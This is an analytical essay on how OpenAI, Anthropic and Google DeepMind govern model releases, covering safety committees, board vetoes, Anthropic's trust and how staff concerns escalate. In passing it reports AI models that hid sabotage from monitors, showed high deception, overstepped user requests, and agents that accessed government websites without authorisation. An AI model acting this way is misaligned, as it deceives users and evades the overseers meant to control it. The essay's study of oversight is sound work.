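Four paragraphs of OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, numbered 8 to 11, set out the SSC's position.

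The charter requires decisions on safety and security to consider only the mission, and paragraph 8 applies that rule to the SSC's own decisions. Members therefore may not weigh the revenue shareholders would lose when they decide whether to delay a model. Advisers at other companies usually have to persuade managers who are allowed to consider that loss.

Paragraph 9 confirms the powers that the nonprofit's board gave the SSC in a unanimous written resolution on 15 September 2024. These cover safety and security in "model development and deployment", so the committee can act before a model is ready to launch. That could have helped at Axon, where the advisers' dispute with management began long before there was a product. OpenAI must also promptly send the attorney general the contract behind the SSC's approval right and any material amendments to it.

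Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the for-profit's board but lets him attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. This makes it harder for management to tell the directors one thing and the SSC another, though it helps less if management withholds information from both.

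Under paragraph 11, the SSC may require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Thresholds can't cover every problem. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the previous model, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. But it was also harder to monitor, and in some tests it could hide sabotage from the company's monitors when told to try. A committee that could only check thresholds might be unable to act on such a trade-off.

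The agreement also requires senior staff of the for-profit to be available every quarter to meet with the attorney general's office and take its questions. Members of a separate nonprofit committee on mission and strategy must be available twice a year.

### The unpublished rules

OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 resolution or the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders don't know what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the definition covers only new model releases, the committee might have no power over a risky use of an old model.

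The California agreement contains no voting rule or quorum for the SSC. It also doesn't make clear what happens if the committee takes no action. An approval right suggests that a model can't be released until the committee agrees, while a power to halt suggests that the release goes ahead unless the committee objects.

The difference could be large on a small committee. OpenAI had named four SSC members by the time of the agreement, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. If four members split evenly, the release would stop under the first arrangement and go ahead under the second. The table assumes that each member independently judges a model correctly 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of a five-member board.

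| Rule for a committee of four | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to halt a release | 65% | 8% |
| Three votes needed to approve a release | 92% | 35% |

The real members may judge less independently, but outsiders still can't estimate how strict the committee is without knowing its default.

OpenAI has also not published a procedure for overriding the SSC. The nonprofit's full board created the committee, so it could presumably narrow the committee's powers after giving the attorney general notice. It is unclear whether the board could reverse a single decision to halt a model. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public". OpenAI could easily fix part of this problem by publishing the committee's voting rule,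 which would reveal no trade secrets.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

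This sworn testimony, from someone in a position to know, shows that the committee has done more than approve whatever management sent it. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that OpenAI normally holds major models until the SSC has reviewed them, which would make delay the default. But as the committee's chair, he has some interest in presenting it as effective.

The quoted testimony omits which models were delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed before releasing them. A formal delay could be a week's wait for a missing document or three months spent building new safeguards. Calculating how often releases were delayed would also require the number of models the SSC reviewed, since two delays would be 40% of five releases but only 4% of fifty.

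The lack of pushback has at least two explanations. Management may have accepted that the SSC had the final say, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management didn't mind. Kolter's word "requested" fits either explanation. An advisory committee might have obtained the same two delays if management already had doubts.

The informal delays may be better evidence that binding power matters. Management can launch a model before answering an advisory board's request for more test data, but a committee whose approval is required can delay the launch by asking a question, without voting against it. Counting only formal refusals would miss this effect, as Marino's model of vetoes implies. To measure it, OpenAI could record the planned launch date before each review and compare it with the actual date.

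### Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it also scored poorly on alignment tests.

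News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. The company abandoned this version but said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it kept much of the work.

OpenAI's management seems to have delayed the model on staff advice. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, while Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part. Neither account mentions the SSC or identifies the executive who made the final decision.

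If these accounts are complete, this is one of the clearest cases of advice changing a release. OpenAI had a model and a launch date, whereas Axon had no armed drone to sell when it paused its project. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised in response to switch to Anthropic's models.

OpenAI was under other pressures, though. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI company executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Launching a model with a known tendency to deceive would have been awkward that week. The loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than four weeks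 and OpenAI could keep selling it.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful. But Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so a stunt like this would be a risky way to attract them.

The SSC could also have influenced the decision without any news report mentioning it. Management may have consulted Kolter privately, or withdrawn the model because it expected the committee to refuse it. The public record isn't enough to tell whether either happened or whether management would have made the same decision anyway.

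If management dropped the model, it can change its mind as soon as it believes a new version is good enough, whereas OpenAI would presumably have needed the SSC's agreement to resume a release the committee had formally halted. Jackson thinks neither arrangement is enough, and that governments should assess new models because competitors have strong incentives to launch regardless of what OpenAI decides.

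### When the advisers favour release

In February 2026 the Safety Advisory Group's judgment supported the launch of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI cited the group when it denied the Midas Project's complaint that the model lacked safeguards required by the company's own framework. Nolan reports that these safeguards were supposed to stop a model from going rogue, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities.

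OpenAI was "confident" that it had obeyed SB 53. It read the rule as applying only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests were inconclusive, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, rather than explaining its reading of the rule in a safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin also helped write the reports by Not For Private Gain, so his criticism of OpenAI isn't fully independent of theirs.

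The dispute shows a weakness in relying on an internal group. Company leaders helped decide whether the model met an unclear standard, and the company then cited their opinion as evidence that it had complied. OpenAI's reading may still be correct, and its advisers may have been right about the model.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC could have required the extra safeguards even if the framework didn't, so it didn't need to resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI said the model had completed its "full testing and governance process", which may have included a review by the committee, but the company didn't say what the committee thought.

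### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The events of November 2023 are the best-known evidence that legal power over OpenAI can fail. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could legally dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the directors. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

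One of those directors, Natasha McCauley, testified by video deposition for Musk's trial. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported that she said the board was worried about resistance to oversight and "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said that after the dismissal, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling it an "evil coup". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

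An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. The crisis therefore didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It does show that a legally valid decision can still fail if the company's employees and funders refuse to accept it. Employees helped to close Google's ethics council in 2019, but at OpenAI they helped to defeat the board.

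A decision by the SSC to delay a model would probably meet less resistance than the old board's removal of a popular chief executive in 2023. That removal threatened the company's future and the value of its shares, whereas a month's delay gives employees little reason to resign. But if management defied the SSC, the nonprofit's strongest response would be to remove the for-profit's directors, which might cause a revolt much like the one in 2023. The committee's main advantage over the old board is the agreement with California, which the attorney general can now ask a court to enforce.

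### Releases that may have skipped review

A veto also fails if the people who hold it don't learn about a release. Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4. It later confirmed that a small test had included an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand.

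A more disputed claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert witness, Schizer testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

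Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume, so his answer isn't evidence that the release happened that way. Musk's side also paid him $1,500 an hour. His general point is still sound. If a board excuses a missed review because nothing went wrong, management learns that it can skip the next one.

This problem has already occurred in practice, in the India test. Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI's own staff may not have controlled when it began, which shows how a partner company can create a gap in review. A company could reduce this risk by setting up its systems so that engineers can't put a model into service without the committee's approval. Without a safeguard like this, the SSC depends on management to recognise that a release needs review and to tell the committee.

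### Directors on both boards

Critics of the 2025 restructuring worried most about who would use the SSC's power. The same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the for-profit that the nonprofit was supposed to supervise. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who formerly led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the agreement gave the committee a "pretty active role" on paper but that much would depend on its members.

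In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI defended the new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she added that directors who sit on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

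Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. Outside lawyers and the for-profit's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

The nonprofit and for-profit boards had nearly the same members for most of the first year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was still the only nonprofit director without a seat on the for-profit's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, which could make it harder for them to judge OpenAI's products impartially.

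Later that month the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He attends the for-profit's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, so his appointment appears to satisfy the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October to meet this requirement.

Christiano is also better qualified than most directors to question the company's tests. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano's experience would strengthen the SSC's work.

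This answers part of the criticism. But even if Kolter and Christiano both sit on a committee of four or five, they would have to persuade at least one director who also sits on the for-profit's board to halt a release by majority vote. If each release instead needed majority approval, the two could block one on a committee of four but not on a committee of five.

### Who does the committee's work

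The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company that trains and tests models continuously. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it still had no chief executive.

Taylor's testimony at Musk's trial adds to this concern. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the SSC doesn't need to run its own research programme. But a committee that relies on the company for every test result is like a board listening to a biased expert, and its veto may have little effect when management plays down a risk.

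The OpenAI Foundation announced plans in 2026 to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health research, jobs, community programmes and resilience to AI's effects. Employing a few independent testers would take a small part of such a budget, and very little compared with the nonprofit's stake in the company, which was worth about $200 billion.

Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the for-profit to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, services and access to technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that puts this into effect, but these terms would make it hard for management to deny the SSC help against the nonprofit's wishes. If the SSC lacks staff, it is probably because the nonprofit's directors, nearly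 all of whom also sit on the for-profit's board, haven't insisted on more.

Staff borrowed from the for-profit would still depend on it for their careers, so outside testers would be better placed to report that a model wasn't ready. The borrowed staff might still be useful for explaining how the model works.

OpenAI could clear up much of this in the public mission report that the agreement requires at least once a year. The first was due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring, and Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that it hadn't yet appeared. The group wants the report to explain when the SSC has delayed models, what resources the committee has, and how it learned of safety incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

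## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: executive sign-off, board approval and an outside trust

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release that management wants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves ordinary release decisions to management, but an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal councils.

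### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a "risk report" every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and some that only staff use, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and the trust.

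Risk reports don't coincide with launches. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but neither the board nor the trust has to vote on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving release decisions. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto, but it is probably a weak one, because the officer works for the company that Amodei runs.

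Anthropic described further steps in the documents it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that a team of specialists examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on these decisions. The directors could still intervene, because they supervise the chief executive.

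### When the board and the trust must approve

A company can defend a risky release by arguing that its model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". If this analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

This argument deserves suspicion because five companies could each justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the other four. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they have less incentive than its executives to accept the argument too easily.

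One gap in the approval rule is that the policy doesn't make the board or the trust responsible for judging whether the marginal-risk argument played "a major role" in a decision. It leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so management may end up deciding when it needs approval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the rule as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk, which would include many more cases than "a major role" does.

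The rule also requires approval of a risk report, not of a model. The report covers models that are already public, and the policy doesn't specify whether a new release must wait for the vote or whether Anthropic must withdraw a model if the vote fails.

The policy also doesn't explain what happens if the board approves a report and the trust rejects it. Since both must approve, either should be able to block it, but there is no deadline, no procedure for settling the dispute and no named person who checks that both approvals exist before the company proceeds. Sharma thinks investors should ask about these gaps. Requiring two approvals may also make each body less careful, as Garfagnini and colleagues' model suggests.

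The trust has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board could therefore remove the trust's right to approve marginal-risk reports without the trust's consent, although the trust could later replace directors who voted for the change.

| Decision | Who decides | The trust's role |
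|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report and resulting release plans | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| Risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Board and trust | Must approve |
| Outside review of a risk report | Required in some cases, or when the trust asks | Can demand a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Changes to the policy | Board | Gives advice |
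| Election of four of the seven directors | Trust | Decides, with further approval needed for one seat |

Anthropic changes the policy often, and issued five versions between February and July 2026. The first, version 3.0, made the largest change. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping its own models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

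Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the rewrite. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to implement the most demanding safeguards alone. The policy adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic hasn't matched their precautions. Anthropic also considers an intermediate situation likely enough to plan for, in which some competitors are close behind and less careful. In that situation, the natural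 argument for going ahead is that Anthropic's model would add little to the risk from competitors' models, so the approval rule may be the main outside check on the decision.

### How the trust's power works

The trust owns one special share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats.

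The trust can therefore replace the people who supervise management, but it doesn't rule on ordinary releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly excludes day-to-day management and strategy from the trustees' authority. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, reports more broadly that the trust can stop company decisions. That description fits the marginal-risk rule but not an ordinary launch.

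Even the trust's majority on the board has depended on filling every seat it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the share offering. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three over a release, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote on his own decision.

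The trust could presumably have ended this by filling the seat. But Sharma notes that the charter proposed for the offering sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats, so the trustees may be able to fill only three of the seven on their own.

The trust can use its power well only if it knows what the company is doing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the trust, explains that the trust receives advance notice of certain important actions by the board. That notice might not cover an ordinary release, which is management's decision. Anthropic (2026) records a useful addition to the policy in April 2026, when the company promised the trust regular briefings and let it request an outside review of a risk report if trustees doubt what management tells them.

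The choice of trustees also matters, and Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and existing trustees elect later ones for one-year terms. In October 2026 there were four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the prominent AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this description. Their experience of running institutions may help them choose directors, but it helps less when they have to judge a risk report.

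### The founders' share and the rules for changing the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes through a holding company. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing new shares can't dilute this percentage and that the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among public shareholders. The Class F share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

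The founders can't remove the trust's directors with their ordinary votes, but they may be able to change the trust. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms the company hadn't published. According to a post by loops, the company's charter had no such mechanism before the offering. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops suspected that any way to bypass the trustees would be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

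Anthropic has since published that agreement, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the Class E votes as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Public investors, who bought Class A shares, would not be able to protect the trust by voting against the founders.

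On this reading, the trust's independence rests partly on the staff. That might protect it, since many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But employees also own shares or hope to, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against its board in 2023. If the trust removed directors to stop a popular release, it might face the same kind of alliance between founders and staff, who, unlike those at OpenAI, would have a legal vote.

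Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms in court. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, so nobody who first bought shares that day could qualify until late 2027. These requirements don't affect other kinds of shareholder lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. But if the trustees neglect their duty, the others entitled to sue would mostly be the people the trust is supposed to watch.

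### Choosing directors compared with stopping a release

A veto can stop a release faster than a power to appoint directors can. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model by voting. If Anthropic's board wanted to release a model, the trustees would have to remove directors, find replacements, and wait for the new board to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. By then, the model might have been public for weeks.

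The power to appoint directors is broader than authority over releases. Directors can deal with a military contract, a change to the safety policy or the way staff use an unreleased model, whereas a committee with authority over releases may have no say in these matters. Meta's Oversight Board does not have such broad authority.

Using these powers also does different amounts of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of release does 30 units of harm. Blocking it with a veto does 5 units of harm through lost goodwill, so the veto is worth using even once. Replacing the directors does 100 units of harm through upheaval, so the trust should do it only if it expects to prevent at least four such releases. Appointment power is therefore better suited to a lasting disagreement about how to run the company than to a dispute about one model, for which a veto is more suitable.

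The trust might influence individual releases without removing any directors. Anthropic says part of the trust's job is to advise the board and the company's leaders, and directors who owe their seats to the trustees have a reason to listen. The evidence from shareholder proposals supports this. But the effect depends on a credible threat of removal, and the public record contains no example of the trust removing a director over safety.

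### The pause of 30 November 2026

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei disclosed the decision in an essay.

Amodei announced the pause, but it isn't clear from this who decided on it. He may have consulted the directors or the trust, or they may have asked for it. The July policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, so nobody outside management had to agree. The policy does require the board and the trust to approve a decision to move forward on marginal-risk grounds.

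The pause is therefore good evidence that executives will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety without an outside body compelling them. The timing strengthens this evidence somewhat, because a newly listed company has a strong reason to avoid disappointing investors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had also indicated in its October filing that most measures to slow frontier AI development would have to apply across the industry, so the company seems to have gone further than its investors had reason to expect.

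But the pause doesn't show what happens when management and its overseers disagree. If Amodei had wanted to release a model that month and the trustees had objected, the trust would have had no direct way to stop him unless his case for release relied heavily on marginal risk. Management can also end the pause under the same rules.

A company that pauses general release can still use its newest models internally or offer them to selected customers. Anthropic's policy treats internal use as an important danger in itself, because a misaligned model that staff rely on could interfere with safety tests or the training of later models.

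### METR's review of the risk report

In July 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published its assessment of that claim on 20 October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

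In the review, examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An adviser without access to those examples could have reached a more favourable conclusion.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has significantly redacted the public version. A model counts as highly capable if it could, for example, replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The redaction condition is easier to meet, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, even if the other three disagree.

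Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can't restrict what they publish except to protect confidential information. They can only comment on a report, normally within 30 days. They receive it at about the same time as the board and the trust, so their criticism may arrive after management has decided. Anthropic has written that it hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report, which would make the advice more useful.

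The policy doesn't require Anthropic to follow a reviewer's recommendations or reply to them. Meta, by comparison, has to reply to its Oversight Board. Anthropic paused general releases almost six weeks after METR's review, for a reason that overlaps with METR's concerns, but the timing alone doesn't show that the review led to the pause. If Anthropic had to answer each criticism in writing, outsiders could see which ones had changed its plans.

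### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has no outside trust, and its parent company, Alphabet, controls it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection. The February 2025 version allowed general release of a model that had reached one of these levels only after a corporate governance body judged the argument for its safety adequate.

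That framework named a type of decision-maker instead of a person. It mentioned three internal councils, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, but set no voting rule for them. The default is cautious, since a model can't proceed until a council approves it. But outsiders can't tell which council made a particular decision or whether an executive could overrule it. Anthropic's policy is clearer on this point because it names two officeholders whom people can hold responsible.

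The best-documented early case is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind described its review in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022). An internal committee of researchers and specialists in ethics, safety and other fields considered the project, and the company consulted more than 30 outside experts on topics such as biosecurity and human rights. In 2021 DeepMind published the system's code and opened a free database of predictions, with a confidence score for each part of a structure.

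The internal reviewers were considering how to release predictions that were useful to science and that the company planned to give away. They drew on a wide range of advice before the release. The case offers little evidence of what a council would do if it wanted to hold back a profitable model that Google's executives were eager to launch.

### Should executives have the final say?

Executives have the most information about a model and can act quickly, which is an argument for letting them decide. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its first policy had the board approve safety tests in advance, but the company dropped this in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Dessein's model of delegation also supports leaving the decision to executives, as long as they and their overseers want nearly the same thing. Giving the decision to two named people also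 makes it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else.

Critics doubt that executives' interests are close enough to the public's. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate the improvement of its own AI. A chief executive who believes this will find it hard to delay a model that speeds up research, even if he sincerely cares about safety.

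Sharma, who works on international AI standards, argues that authority to pause isn't enough without money and consequences. His first proposal is to state who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause, including a chief executive, would have to record their name and reasons before the release.

The second proposal is to prepare for the cost of a delay. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would work out how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, promises to customers, financial forecasts and staff pay. Sharma describes the 90 days as a stress test, meant to show in advance whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. The board could then set money aside or avoid contracts that would make a delay unaffordable.

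Anthropic probably has enough cash to absorb a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. If the delay cost it 25% of that quarter's revenue, it would lose $4.2 billion, or about 3% of its cash. Its computing commitments, which he estimates at roughly $800 billion, put more pressure on the company because it has to keep growing to pay for them. A reserve also can't replace customers who leave for a competitor's newer model. The proposal would therefore remove one excuse for refusing a delay but leave the main commercial reason in place.

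Finally, Sharma wants any breach of a safeguard reported promptly to the responsible board committee, which would require a plan to correct it and impose clear consequences. Business customers could also negotiate the right to be told when a promised protection changes.

Recording overrides would take little effort, but Anthropic would have few to record at first. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the ordinary decision themselves, so there is no formal objection for them to override. The company could start with the comments that staff already write on each draft risk report, which go to the board and the trust along with the decision. It could require the two executives to answer the most serious comments in writing before a model's release.

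## Whether concerns reach the board: staff interviews and incident records

A board's veto is of little use if concerns don't reach the board. At Anthropic, the directors receive staff comments on each risk report along with management's decision. At other companies, an engineer who notices a problem may have to persuade several managers before anyone with the power to halt a release learns of it, and the concern could get lost along the way.

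### The parts of an escalation path

An escalation path starts with a trigger for review, such as a test score above a set level, a planned launch or an employee's complaint. The rules must also specify who may refer a case. Meta's Oversight Board takes appeals from users as well as referrals from Meta, whereas a committee that hears only from the chief executive relies on the person whose decisions it reviews to refer cases.

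The rule on who may withdraw a case is easy to overlook. If a manager can refer a problem and then withdraw it because the team has fixed it, the board never gets to judge the fix. A stricter rule would let only the board close a case, after asking the person who raised the concern.

Deadlines matter because a manager can keep a concern from going further by not answering it. A company could escalate any concern left unanswered for two days and hold the launch until someone answers.

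Direct access to directors lets staff bypass managers who have a stake in a launch. Axon offered a version of this when it made a member of its ethics board an ombudsperson. But staff will use such a route only if they feel safe. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company's human resources department had given him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, he could reach the directors but had no protection for doing so.

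SB 53's anonymous reporting channel gives staff some protection, but less on a small team, where a manager can guess who saw a particular test result. The quarterly reports to directors may also arrive long after a launch.

### What each handover costs

Suppose a concern must pass three people, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the board 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The five-member board in the earlier example stops 84% of the dangerous models it considers, so it would stop only 43% of all dangerous models.

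The table compares shortening this chain with changing the board's voting rule. It assumes that staff raise a concern about every model, rightly or wrongly, and that a model goes ahead if the concern doesn't reach the board.

| People the concern must pass | Votes needed to block | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 43% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 51% | 43% |
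| 2 | 3 | 54% | 10% |
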